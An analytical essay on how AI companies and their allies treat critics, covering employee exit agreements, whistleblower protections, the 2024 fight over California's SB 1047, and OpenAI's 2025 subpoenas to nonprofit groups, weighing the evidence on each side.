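Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares there would have vested, though he still holds shares in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Few people would leave so soon before a large payment just to gain attention. A sacrifice like this makes a warning more credible because it shows that the person is sincere, but it doesn't show that the warning is correct. Colleagues who stay may also sincerely believe that all is well, whether because of self-serving bias or better information.

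### What current employees can say

Most public criticism still comes from people who have left or are about to leave. CNN's *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door* (2026) described a wave of such departures in February, including that of a former head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, who warned that "the world is in peril".

In autumn 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, released interviews with current and former employees of AI laboratories about their personal views on the risk that AI destroys humanity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that such interviews come mostly from former employees. He attributed this to pressure from workplace culture and sometimes to a lack of permission to speak, especially at Anthropic. Mowshowitz sympathises with the critics and did not explain how he knew about the permissions.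 Former employees may also be over-represented because the most worried people are the most likely to leave.

Current staff sometimes speak openly. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads part of Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone. According to TechSpot (2026), Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling a superintelligent system. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a similar debate among people at OpenAI. So whatever restrictions Anthropic has, they do not amount to a ban on alarming statements.

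The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies, suggest that this freedom is limited. A copy of the list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, as did Anthropic's chief science officer, so ordinary employees took little risk by agreeing with them. Yet 267 people, almost one in four, withheld their names. Some may dislike publicity, but if this many prefer anonymity when their bosses have signed the same text, very few are likely to criticise those bosses under their own names.

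Published rules would help outsiders judge what staff can say. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in July 2025 that of the seven companies it graded, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it had done so after the exit agreements became public.

### How silence makes critics easier to dismiss

A non-disparagement agreement reduces the number of informed people who speak. It can also damage the credibility of the few who still do, even if no one attacks them.

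Suppose 20 employees know whether a laboratory has a serious safety problem. If it does, each has a 50% chance of speaking out. If it doesn't, each still has a 10% chance of complaining for some other reason. The public would then expect to hear from about ten people if the problem is real and about two if it is not. Suppose also that a secret agreement makes each person only a fifth as likely to speak. A real problem would then produce about two complaints, and a listener who has never heard of the agreement would assume they were made for other reasons. A listener who knows about the agreement should conclude the opposite, because two complaints are now about five times as likely if the problem is real as if it is not. OpenAI's agreement forbade signers to mention it, so most people could not take it into account until May 2024.

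Departures also reduce the number of critics inside a company. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months, as Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI*. Some may have left for better jobs. Current employees have more recent information but more to lose by sharing it, and a company can dismiss former employees as out of date or disgruntled.

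Leopold Aschenbrenner's case shows how hard it can be to tell whether such a description is fair. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 and accused him of leaking. *OpenAI #8*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises his account. He said he had written a memo about poor security and shared it with the board after a major security incident, and that OpenAI reprimanded him and then looked for a reason to dismiss him. He maintained that the document he was accused of leaking contained nothing confidential and that sharing it was normal practice at the company. OpenAI later told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal. It also disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident, and told the board about it, before he joined.

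As in Google's dispute with Gebru and Mitchell, both accounts could be partly true. To judge between them, outsiders would need to read the document and know how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material. Without that evidence, calling him a "leaker" damages his reputation for discretion but doesn't settle whether OpenAI's security was poor.

### Legal protection for people who speak

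In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking for a "right to warn". They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and asked for protection from reprisals and a way to raise concerns anonymously. Whistleblower law mostly protects people who report that their employer has broken the law, and many of the risks that worried the signatories did not involve illegal conduct.

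California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, partly fills that gap. Since January 2026 it has barred developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or from using contracts to prevent such reports. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a problem by chance may not qualify.

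The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and companies could not make people sign away their rights under it. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI in autumn 2026, where Kokotajlo testified, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner submitted a statement that also called for whistleblower protections, according to Zvi Mowshowitz.

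Neither measure would have helped Kokotajlo much in 2024. He wanted to state publicly a general judgement about how OpenAI would behave, not report a specific danger or violation. SB 53 and the federal bill mainly protect people who report to officials or to their own company. Someone who wants to warn the public still depends on what their contract allows and how much they can afford to lose.

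## The fight over California's SB 1047 in 2024

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a tougher predecessor to SB 53, also by State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill had needed only his signature to become law, and it would have cost the largest AI developers money. If the economic argument is right, attacks on the bill's supporters should have increased at this time.

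### What the bill required and who would have paid

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million of computing power. It also covered companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. In July, Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that no publicly released model had yet used 10²⁶ operations.

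Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety plan. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would check each developer every year, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general.

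Developers would have paid for the tests and audits, and cloud companies would have paid to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model that used $100 million of computing, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, plus any damages. Developers could not have used contracts to pass this liability on to customers. A start-up that spent $5 million on training would have owed nothing, though it might have suffered if a large developer had stopped publishing models that it relied on.

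*SB 1047* (2024), a favourable analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the bill's requirements "not onerous", partly because developers said they already ran similar tests.

### Objections to the bill itself

Some of the more serious objections came from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that had invested in OpenAI and many start-ups. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, argued for the firm that computing power is a poor measure of danger, because better methods will soon let smaller models do what the largest do today. That is a good argument, but it doesn't support his conclusion that the threshold would "quickly expand" to catch start-ups. A small model that matched the largest ones would use fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the bill wouldn't cover it. Cheaper computing would also exempt more models. If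 prices halved, a training run that had cost $150 million would cost $75 million and fall below the threshold. The bill was therefore more likely to miss dangerous models than to expand to start-ups.

Midha also wanted the law to punish people who misuse AI rather than its developers. He compared the bill to blaming car makers for accidents in cars that drivers had modified. His colleague Martin Casado later called developer liability a break with 30 to 40 years of policy, as Fortune (2024) reported. Wiener answered that injured people could already sue any developer under existing law. But Casado was right that the bill would have changed something, because a duty to test a model before release goes further than a right to sue afterwards.

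Models that anyone can download and modify raised a harder problem. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) noted that a determined person could remove the safeguards from the best of these open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might well decide that a developer who released a dangerous model in that form had not taken reasonable care. So although the bill did not ban open models, Meta had reason to worry because it published its models.

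Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat whose congressional district covers much of Silicon Valley, thought the science of AI safety was too young to legislate on. Lovely (2024) pointed out in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that Lofgren had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capital. Voters may want to know about that money, but it doesn't show that her argument was wrong.

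### The claim that founders could go to jail

The best-known false claim about SB 1047 had some basis in its early versions. Developers had to certify their compliance to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and the California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, an amended version of the bill, required them to do so "under penalty of perjury". An early draft also let developers determine in advance that they could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in a model. Chris Lengerich criticised that draft, warning that a developer whose prediction turned out wrong "might go to jail".

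Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises start-ups, took the claim to legislators. In a letter that Geek News Central (2024) quoted in June, it said developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate" misuse. Andreessen Horowitz's version was partly accurate. The introduction to Midha's interview said that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the agency could lead to jail for perjury, which was correct if the developer lied deliberately. Midha then said that no rational founder or academic would "risk jail time" to advance AI, although the bill would have applied to very few founders or academics. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the trade group Chamber of Progress, was more careful, quoting the perjury clause and citing the maximum sentence of four years.

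Under California law, a person commits perjury only by wilfully stating something they know to be false. Suppose a chief technology officer certifies that a model passed its safety tests, and six months later somebody uses it to attack a power grid. She has committed perjury if she knew the model had failed, but not if she believed the results, however badly she misjudged the model. The Brookings article called the jail claim a misrepresentation because it presented a penalty for lying as a penalty for poor foresight. The article also acknowledged a more reasonable concern, that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause. Legislators then replaced the perjury penalty with ordinary civil liability before the bill reached Newsom.

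Zeff (2025) wrote in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, a TechCrunch article about later disputes, that venture capital firms had spread the rumour and that the Brookings Institution had labelled it a misrepresentation. Brookings, however, says its publications represent only their authors' views.

It is hard to tell whether the firms knew the claim was wrong. Wiener explained the law to both on 1 July, so neither could claim ignorance after that. Some people with no obvious financial stake also misread the bill. Researchers at Caltech objected that developers would have to guarantee every possible use of a model would be safe. The bill at that point required "reasonable assurance", which it expressly distinguished from full or practical certainty.

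Andreessen Horowitz also said that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of cost. The June text had no dollar threshold for fine-tuning, but it set a very high threshold for computing power, so the claim was literally defensible but misled start-ups. Wiener was also inexact when he told the two firms that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe. According to the committee's analysis two weeks earlier, the bill also allowed action over an imminent risk.

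All of these statements were about the bill. They may have misled legislators and founders, but they did not discredit anyone in particular.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The main personal charge was against Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher who runs the Center for AI Safety. The center's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047 and helped draft it. Gray Swan, a start-up that Hendrycks co-founded to test and secure AI models, launched publicly on 16 July 2024. Three days later, Brandon Gorrell wrote in the online magazine Pirate Wires (2024) that Hendrycks might profit from the demand for safety testing that the bill would create.

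Hendrycks replied that the audits would resemble an accountant's, checking whether a developer had done what it promised rather than whether its tests were good. He said Gray Swan did not intend to offer them. Gorrell answered in Pirate Wires that developers would still need test data, which Gray Swan's product Shade could supply.

Much of the charge was true. Hendrycks owned part of Gray Swan, a company that sold safety testing, and he was promoting a bill that required safety testing. When he testified for the bill on 2 July, Gray Swan had not been publicly announced, so outsiders could not easily have known about his stake. But Gorrell did not show that Gray Swan planned to sell services for complying with the bill, or that Hendrycks supported it for money.

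On 25 July, within a week of the article, Gray Swan (2024) said that it took no position on SB 1047 and would not design its products to meet the audit requirements. It announced that Hendrycks would stay on as an unpaid adviser but give up his entire stake, to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict".

Gorrell's article was a personal attack but not a smear, because he signed it and most of it was accurate. The finances of someone who drafts a law are also a fair subject, even though anyone could read the bill and judge the audits. The Assembly was due to vote in August, so the timing fits the prediction that attacks increase before a decision, but Gray Swan's launch that week explains it at least as well. Nothing in the article or the replies shows that an AI company or investor ordered the article.

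Other attacks had much less evidence behind them. Daniel Jeffries wrote on X that Hendrycks was among the people who "can convincingly lie about their intentions". He based this on listening to Hendrycks for several hours and on an infographic about open models. The newsletter From the New World said the bill served only "AI Doom's billionaire donors". Readers could check Gorrell's claim that Hendrycks owned shares, but they had no similar way to check claims about his secret intentions.

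Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, made a mistake in Hendrycks's favour when it first said he had given away about $20 million of shares after "trolls" attacked him. It later explained that his Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and that by his own account he had turned down $20 million of shares in Elon Musk's company xAI. Hendrycks advised xAI for $1 a year and later took a similar role at the data company Scale AI for $12, according to Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*.

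### Fei-Fei Li and Andreessen Horowitz

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor often called the "godmother of AI", was probably the bill's most influential academic opponent. She wrote in Fortune that its shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", would devastate open-source development, because developers cannot switch off a model that other people have downloaded. Andreessen Horowitz had recently invested in her start-up, which was worth about $1 billion. Lovely reported that her Fortune article did not mention the investment.

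Her argument was better than many of the bill's supporters admitted. Amendments in June had limited the shutdown duty to modified models and copies "controlled by a developer", but another line referred to "a covered model" without that limit until legislators added the missing words in August. Her claim that the bill would harm "budding coders" was weaker, since hardly any of them could spend $100 million on training.

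Hendrycks gave up his stake after public criticism. Li kept her company and her investor, and Newsom named her an AI adviser on the day he vetoed the bill. Goldman's article about Hendrycks recounted the Gray Swan dispute and listed Li among the bill's opponents without mentioning who had invested in her company. The omission is a small example, and the article was about Hendrycks, but it fits the pattern.

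There were some good reasons to treat them differently. Hendrycks helped write the rules, while Li only commented on them. He could sell his shares in a side project, but she could not easily return an investor's money. It is also easier to see how he might have profited, because required testing increases demand for testing tools. The bill would not have covered Li's company unless it trained a very expensive model, so her clearest interest was in staying on good terms with an investor that was fighting the bill.

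Despite these differences, Li's article should have mentioned Andreessen Horowitz's investment, for the same reason that readers needed to know about Gray Swan. Neither financial tie shows that Li or Hendrycks was insincere. The bill's supporters used Li's investor against her much as its opponents had used Gray Swan against Hendrycks. Lovely, who publicised Li's link, is himself an effective altruist, according to Astral Codex Ten.

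### Where the AI companies stood

The large developers disagreed about the bill. Meta told lawmakers that it would "deter AI innovation in California", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), and Google also opposed it. OpenAI came out against it in August, saying the federal government should regulate serious AI risks because they concern national security. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law. Musk supported the bill, although xAI would have had to comply with it.

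Anthropic first asked for extensive changes. Above all, it wanted the state to penalise poor safety practices only once harm had occurred or was imminent. Legislators largely agreed, which a Brookings author thought greatly weakened the bill. On 21 August Anthropic told Newsom that the amended version was likely to be "a feasible compliance burden", as IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reported. At the same time, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill.

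Midha had called SB 1047 "blatant regulatory capture" by large technology companies. That is hard to believe because OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, even if they could have borne its costs more easily than a new rival.

Share prices after the veto give a rough measure of how much listed companies stood to lose from the bill. Prediction markets gave it a 33 per cent chance of becoming law the day before the veto, according to Astral Codex Ten. If the law would have cut a company's value by 15 per cent, the veto should have raised its shares by about 5 per cent. Shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by an average of about 0.5 per cent, the same as the Nasdaq. Ordinary daily movements could have hidden an expected loss of 2 or 3 per cent, but not a devastating one. The test does not directly measure what OpenAI, Anthropic or Andreessen Horowitz's start-ups stood to lose,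 because their shares did not trade publicly. Investors may also have expected similar laws elsewhere whatever Newsom did, while Midha feared that other states would copy California.

### The veto and what influenced it

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. According to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He then convened the working group whose advice preceded SB 53.

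Astral Codex Ten did not believe Newsom's stated reason, because hardly anyone in the debate had asked for stricter rules on small models. It attributed his decision to lobbying by wealthy allies, especially the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to the campaign against removing Newsom from office in 2021. This is plausible, but the blog relied on anonymous supporters of the bill and admitted that it did not fully understand Conway's motives. Newsom's reason is also coherent, since Midha had made a similar point about smaller models. However, it is a better argument for a broader law than for no law.

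Opposition grew during the summer. The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, but nine senators voted against the final version, even though legislators had softened it since the first vote. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reported that eight Democratic members of Congress from California had asked Newsom for a veto. Lobbying, honest objections and false claims all reached lawmakers in the same months, so it is impossible to tell from the votes which of them mattered. Ordinary Californians were not obviously persuaded, and supported the bill by 62 per cent to 25 in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on.

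False claims had a clearer effect on the text of the bill. The Brookings author thought misreadings had helped produce several of the final amendments, including the removal of the perjury penalty and the change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". But fair critics had also asked for some of these changes.

There is no good evidence that the attacks on Hendrycks changed the outcome. Both houses passed the bill about a month after he gave up his shares, and none of the reasons Newsom gave for his veto involved him. The influence of Li's article is easier to trace. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, relied on Li's reputation in opposing the bill, and the members of Congress who asked for a veto cited the article too. Neither Pelosi nor those members mentioned Andreessen Horowitz's investment, and it isn't clear whether they knew about it.

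## OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics in 2025

A year after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that makes large AI developers disclose more about safety and protects some whistleblowers. Encode, a policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, had helped draft it. In August 2025, while legislators were still debating the bill, OpenAI sent Encode a subpoena that covered all its documents about SB 53. At least six other nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI also received subpoenas that year. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk, who was suing the company, was working with them. Several recipients thought OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate them.

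### What the restructuring was worth

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Musk gave it $38 million, left its board in 2018 and founded a rival, xAI, in 2023, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). By 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* put the restructured company's possible value at up to $500 billion. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were still deciding whether to allow the plan.

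Critics of the restructuring plan wanted the nonprofit to keep more money and control. When OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, its nonprofit arm, the OpenAI Foundation, held a stake worth about $130 billion, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. That was roughly a quarter of the company at a $500 billion valuation. Each additional percentage point for the foundation would have cost the other shareholders about $5 billion, so a critic who persuaded an attorney general to insist on slightly better terms for the foundation could have cost them billions.

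The dispute over control is harder to value in money. All but one of the foundation's board members also sit on the company's board. A speaker on Lawfare argued that the company's new legal form also favours shareholders over the public, because only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose.

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 over its move away from its nonprofit origins. In February 2025 he tried to buy the company for $97 billion. A court filing later showed that he had asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to help finance the bid, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg*. That April OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims accusing Musk of running a campaign against it, and in August Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that he had to face them. The methods OpenAI alleged included press statements, social media posts and "a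 sham bid for OpenAI's assets", according to NDTV's *Musk's Lawyers Ask US Judge To Block OpenAI*. If Musk had also paid nonprofits to attack OpenAI, records of the payments could have supported the counterclaims.

### What a subpoena asks of an outsider

In a US federal lawsuit, a lawyer for either side can subpoena someone outside the case without first asking a judge. Under the rule reproduced in OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 45*, the lawyer must take reasonable steps to avoid causing undue burden or expense.

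Someone who is not a party to the lawsuit and thinks a subpoena for documents goes too far can object in writing. Justia's *Rule 45* gives the deadline as 14 days after delivery or the date the documents are due, whichever comes first. The recipient then does not have to produce anything unless a judge orders it, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's *The Basics of Responding to Third-Party Subpoenas in Federal Court*. The side that wants the documents has to negotiate, go to court or give up.

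A judge who orders an outsider to comply must protect it from significant expense. Guidance on the U.S. Courts site says that many judges count the labour of finding and reviewing documents, and sometimes lawyers' fees. Technically, however, this protection starts only once the outsider has objected and the other side has asked for an order. A small group that begins searching its files as soon as the subpoena arrives may therefore never recover the cost. Even a group that objects will probably bear some of it unless the judge cancels the whole subpoena, according to Troutman's *Does Rule 45 Protect Nonparties From Undue Burden?*

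### Who received them and what OpenAI wanted

OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Field (2025) named them in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* in The Verge.

According to Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, Encode received a subpoena in early August, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received another in his own name. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home during dinner.

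The Midas Project monitors AI companies, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee. It had published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on how OpenAI grew from a nonprofit into a commercial giant, and had gathered more than 10,000 signatures on an open letter about OpenAI's restructuring. On 19 August, a man with legal papers knocked on Johnston's door in Oklahoma while Johnston was away in California. Johnston received two 15-page subpoenas from OpenAI by email, one for himself and one for the group.

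The other five recipients were:

- the San Francisco Foundation, which had asked California's attorney general to protect the nonprofit's assets
- the Future of Life Institute, whose president, Max Tegmark, also received a subpoena of his own
- Ekō, a campaign group
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology
- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), which had supported a state bill that could have hindered the restructuring

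Encode had filed an amicus brief in Musk's case, a document that gives the court an outsider's view without making the outsider a party. Johnston says neither he nor The Midas Project had any part in the case. OpenAI's stated reason for approaching the groups other than Encode was their opposition to the restructuring, not any court filing.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the nine requests to Encode, and Zvi Mowshowitz transcribed them in *OpenAI #15*, a post very hostile to the company. Five concerned Musk and his supposed allies, including whether Musk had helped to found or fund Encode. A sixth covered attempts to buy OpenAI. Two listed the Future of Life Institute alongside Musk, Meta and Zuckerberg. Musk had helped to fund the institute in its early years, but it also works on AI risk, so OpenAI was asking for ordinary messages between two groups with similar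 aims.

The remaining three requests went well beyond Musk. OpenAI wanted the name of everyone who had ever funded Encode, with amounts and dates. It also wanted every document about OpenAI's governance or structure, and every document about SB 53 or the bill's potential effect on OpenAI. To comply, Encode would have had to hand over its messages to lawmakers, journalists and former employees, though none of the requests mentioned them. The subpoena to the Midas Project was similar but did not mention SB 53. OpenAI reportedly asked Legal Advocates for its documents on SB 1047 and on AB 501, a bill that might have barred the conversion.

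### OpenAI's explanation

After Calvin described the subpoenas publicly in October, Kwon wrote in response that OpenAI was defending itself against a competitor who wanted to damage it for his own financial benefit. Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and was one of the first outside groups to file in support of Musk. Kwon thought it odd for a safety organisation to take Musk's side, and wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI.

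He described subpoenas as a routine step that involves no accusation or penalty. He wrote that an organisation that enters a lawsuit should expect one, and can say so if it has no relevant documents. He also defended the word "all" in the request about SB 53 as standard language, which lawyers on both sides then negotiate to narrow.

As for the deputy at Calvin's door, OpenAI's outside law firm had told Kwon that it used its normal delivery company, that deputies often do such work part-time, and that someone had phoned Calvin beforehand. Home delivery is common. In the same lawsuit, people working for Musk tried 11 times to hand a subpoena to a former interim OpenAI chief executive, as Eslinger (2025) reported in *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'*.

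Kwon gave a similar reason for approaching the other groups. Several organisations, some of them new, had campaigned against the restructuring after Musk sued, and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for the company, told reporters that the groups kept avoiding the question. According to The Decoder, she wanted to know whether their backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors".

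There are good reasons to take this seriously. Musk owned a competitor and had approached at least one powerful ally about a takeover. His lawyers said most communications about the bid had been oral, which made evidence from other people more useful. A group that claims to be independent while taking a rival's money would be misleading the public, and OpenAI would be right to expose it.

But the argument justifies some of the requests much better than others. Asking about money from Musk would have revealed any hidden sponsorship by him. A list of every donor could also have revealed funding from other competitors, but it would have exposed donors with no connection to the industry. Encode's private discussions of SB 53 had even less to do with the lawsuit. The San Francisco Foundation says it had told OpenAI months earlier, at a meeting about the restructuring, that it had no relationship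 with Musk. OpenAI did not have to accept an informal denial, but it could have asked for a formal one without demanding everything the foundation had about OpenAI's structure.

### Calvin, Johnston and a dissenter at OpenAI

Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode, had never spoken to its staff and had nothing to do with SB 53. He accepted that OpenAI might have been acting in good faith if it had asked Encode only about Musk, but he objected to its demand for his private messages about SB 53 while legislators were still considering the bill. He waited until Newsom had signed the bill to publish his account because he did not want to distract from it.

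Calvin also disputed Kwon's statement that OpenAI had not opposed the bill. He said the company had written to Newsom proposing to waive the bill's requirements for any developer that did evaluation work with the federal government. Kwon wrote that OpenAI was one of the few laboratories still testing its models with CAISI, a federal body, so the waiver would presumably have exempted OpenAI. Kwon called the company's proposals "comments for harmonization with other standards". OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company preferred one national standard to fifty state ones, which is a reasonable position for a developer. But a company that asks for an exemption from a bill also has an interest in learning how the bill's supporters are lobbying.

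Johnston said he would happily have told OpenAI whether Musk funded him, and that his answer would have been "man I wish". His group's tax return showed income of less than $75,000 for the previous year, which limits what Musk could have given that year but doesn't rule out a small or later gift. Johnston was more worried about his sources. Former employees had criticised OpenAI to him in confidence for *The OpenAI Files*, and complying fully with the subpoena would have given OpenAI their messages.

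Johnston also told Field that every insurer he approached afterwards refused to sell him legal insurance, and that at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Only Johnston has reported these refusals. If he is right, the subpoenas made his next legal dispute riskier even though he had not handed over the full set of documents.

Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, publicly criticised the company in a personal capacity and said he was possibly risking his career. He agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us" and that OpenAI had a legitimate role in debates about regulation. But he warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", and reminded colleagues of the trust OpenAI had lost over its exit agreements. His objection is better evidence than one from a campaigner who already disliked OpenAI, because he accepted much of the company's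 case against Musk.

### The cost of answering

Calvin estimated that free legal help saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, although Encode refused much of what OpenAI wanted. Complying in full would have cost far more. If each of its three employees had 5,000 messages and documents about OpenAI or SB 53, and a reviewer could check 50 an hour, the review would take 300 hours, or two and a half weeks of work for the entire staff. A lawyer charging $400 an hour would bill $120,000 for it, which is more than The Midas Project's annual income. Even a $10,000 bill for a written objection would have taken at least 13 per cent of that income.

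Such sums would have been negligible to OpenAI. If the subpoenas cost it $200,000 in total, they would have paid for themselves by cutting just 0.004 percentage points from the chance that it would give up one more percentage point of the company. This doesn't show that OpenAI made this calculation. Musk was seeking $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. A company facing a claim of that size would spend $200,000 on almost any evidence that might help its defence.

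James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. He doubted that the information was relevant to the lawsuit, because the links to Musk were so speculative, and he thought tactics that might be suitable between two giant companies were oppressive when used on small nonprofits. He seems too dismissive about relevance, because the counterclaims gave OpenAI a real reason to ask about Musk. His point about fees is stronger, since paying them would have cost OpenAI very little and removed much of the burden.

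### What happened to the demands

Encode sent a written objection, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon said the two sides' lawyers had civil exchanges in which Encode's lawyer denied having some of the documents and refused to respond to other requests. By mid-October the period for gathering evidence had closed, and Kwon complained that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. Johnston's lawyers told him he did not have to produce everything, and as of October he had not.

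There is no known ruling on any of the nonprofits' subpoenas. The closest is a judge's comment in August 2025 about the evidence OpenAI was seeking on Musk's attempts to acquire the company. The judge had allowed OpenAI to pursue this subject but was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" it was attempting. Calvin described this as a magistrate judge chastising OpenAI. The comment suggests that the court thought OpenAI was asking for too much, but it did not decide what Encode or anyone else had to hand over.

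OpenAI was more persistent with Meta, which was also not a party to the case. It asked the judge to order Meta to produce its communications about the takeover bid, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's lawyers try to block OpenAI's bid to obtain Meta documents*. If Calvin's account is right, OpenAI made no similar effort to enforce its demands on Encode. It may have decided that Encode had nothing useful or that an already impatient judge would refuse, or it may never have cared much about getting the documents.

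OpenAI also complained to California's Fair Political Practices Commission that CANI had broken lobbying laws and had hidden ties to Musk, as Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025) reported.

OpenAI has published no evidence that Musk paid any of the seven groups to oppose it. In November 2026 OpenAI still had a page on its website accusing Musk of running a smear campaign and coordinating with Zuckerberg, but the page named no nonprofits. The groups' refusals mean that nobody has fully checked their finances, but OpenAI had obtained documents from Musk and xAI and had every reason to publicise any payment it found.

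The trial did not answer the question either. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted that the jurors also did not rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved improperly. Musk said he would appeal.

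The subpoenas largely failed to silence the groups, if that was OpenAI's aim. Calvin's account spread widely. According to the Economic Security Project, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that includes the nonprofit TechEquity, was still criticising the company in 2026, partly using evidence from Musk's lawsuit. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that reporters were now writing about the subpoenas instead of the restructuring.

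### Intimidation or ordinary litigation

Some facts that look suspicious fit both explanations. The subpoenas arrived shortly before decisions on SB 53 and the restructuring, when, according to the economic argument, a company will put the most pressure on its critics. But August was also when the judge allowed OpenAI's counterclaims to proceed. The choice of recipients also fits both explanations. The Tech Oversight Project released *The OpenAI Files* jointly with The Midas Project, yet by October it had not reported receiving a subpoena. OpenAI would have had reason to include it whether the aim was to frighten critics or to look for funding from Musk.

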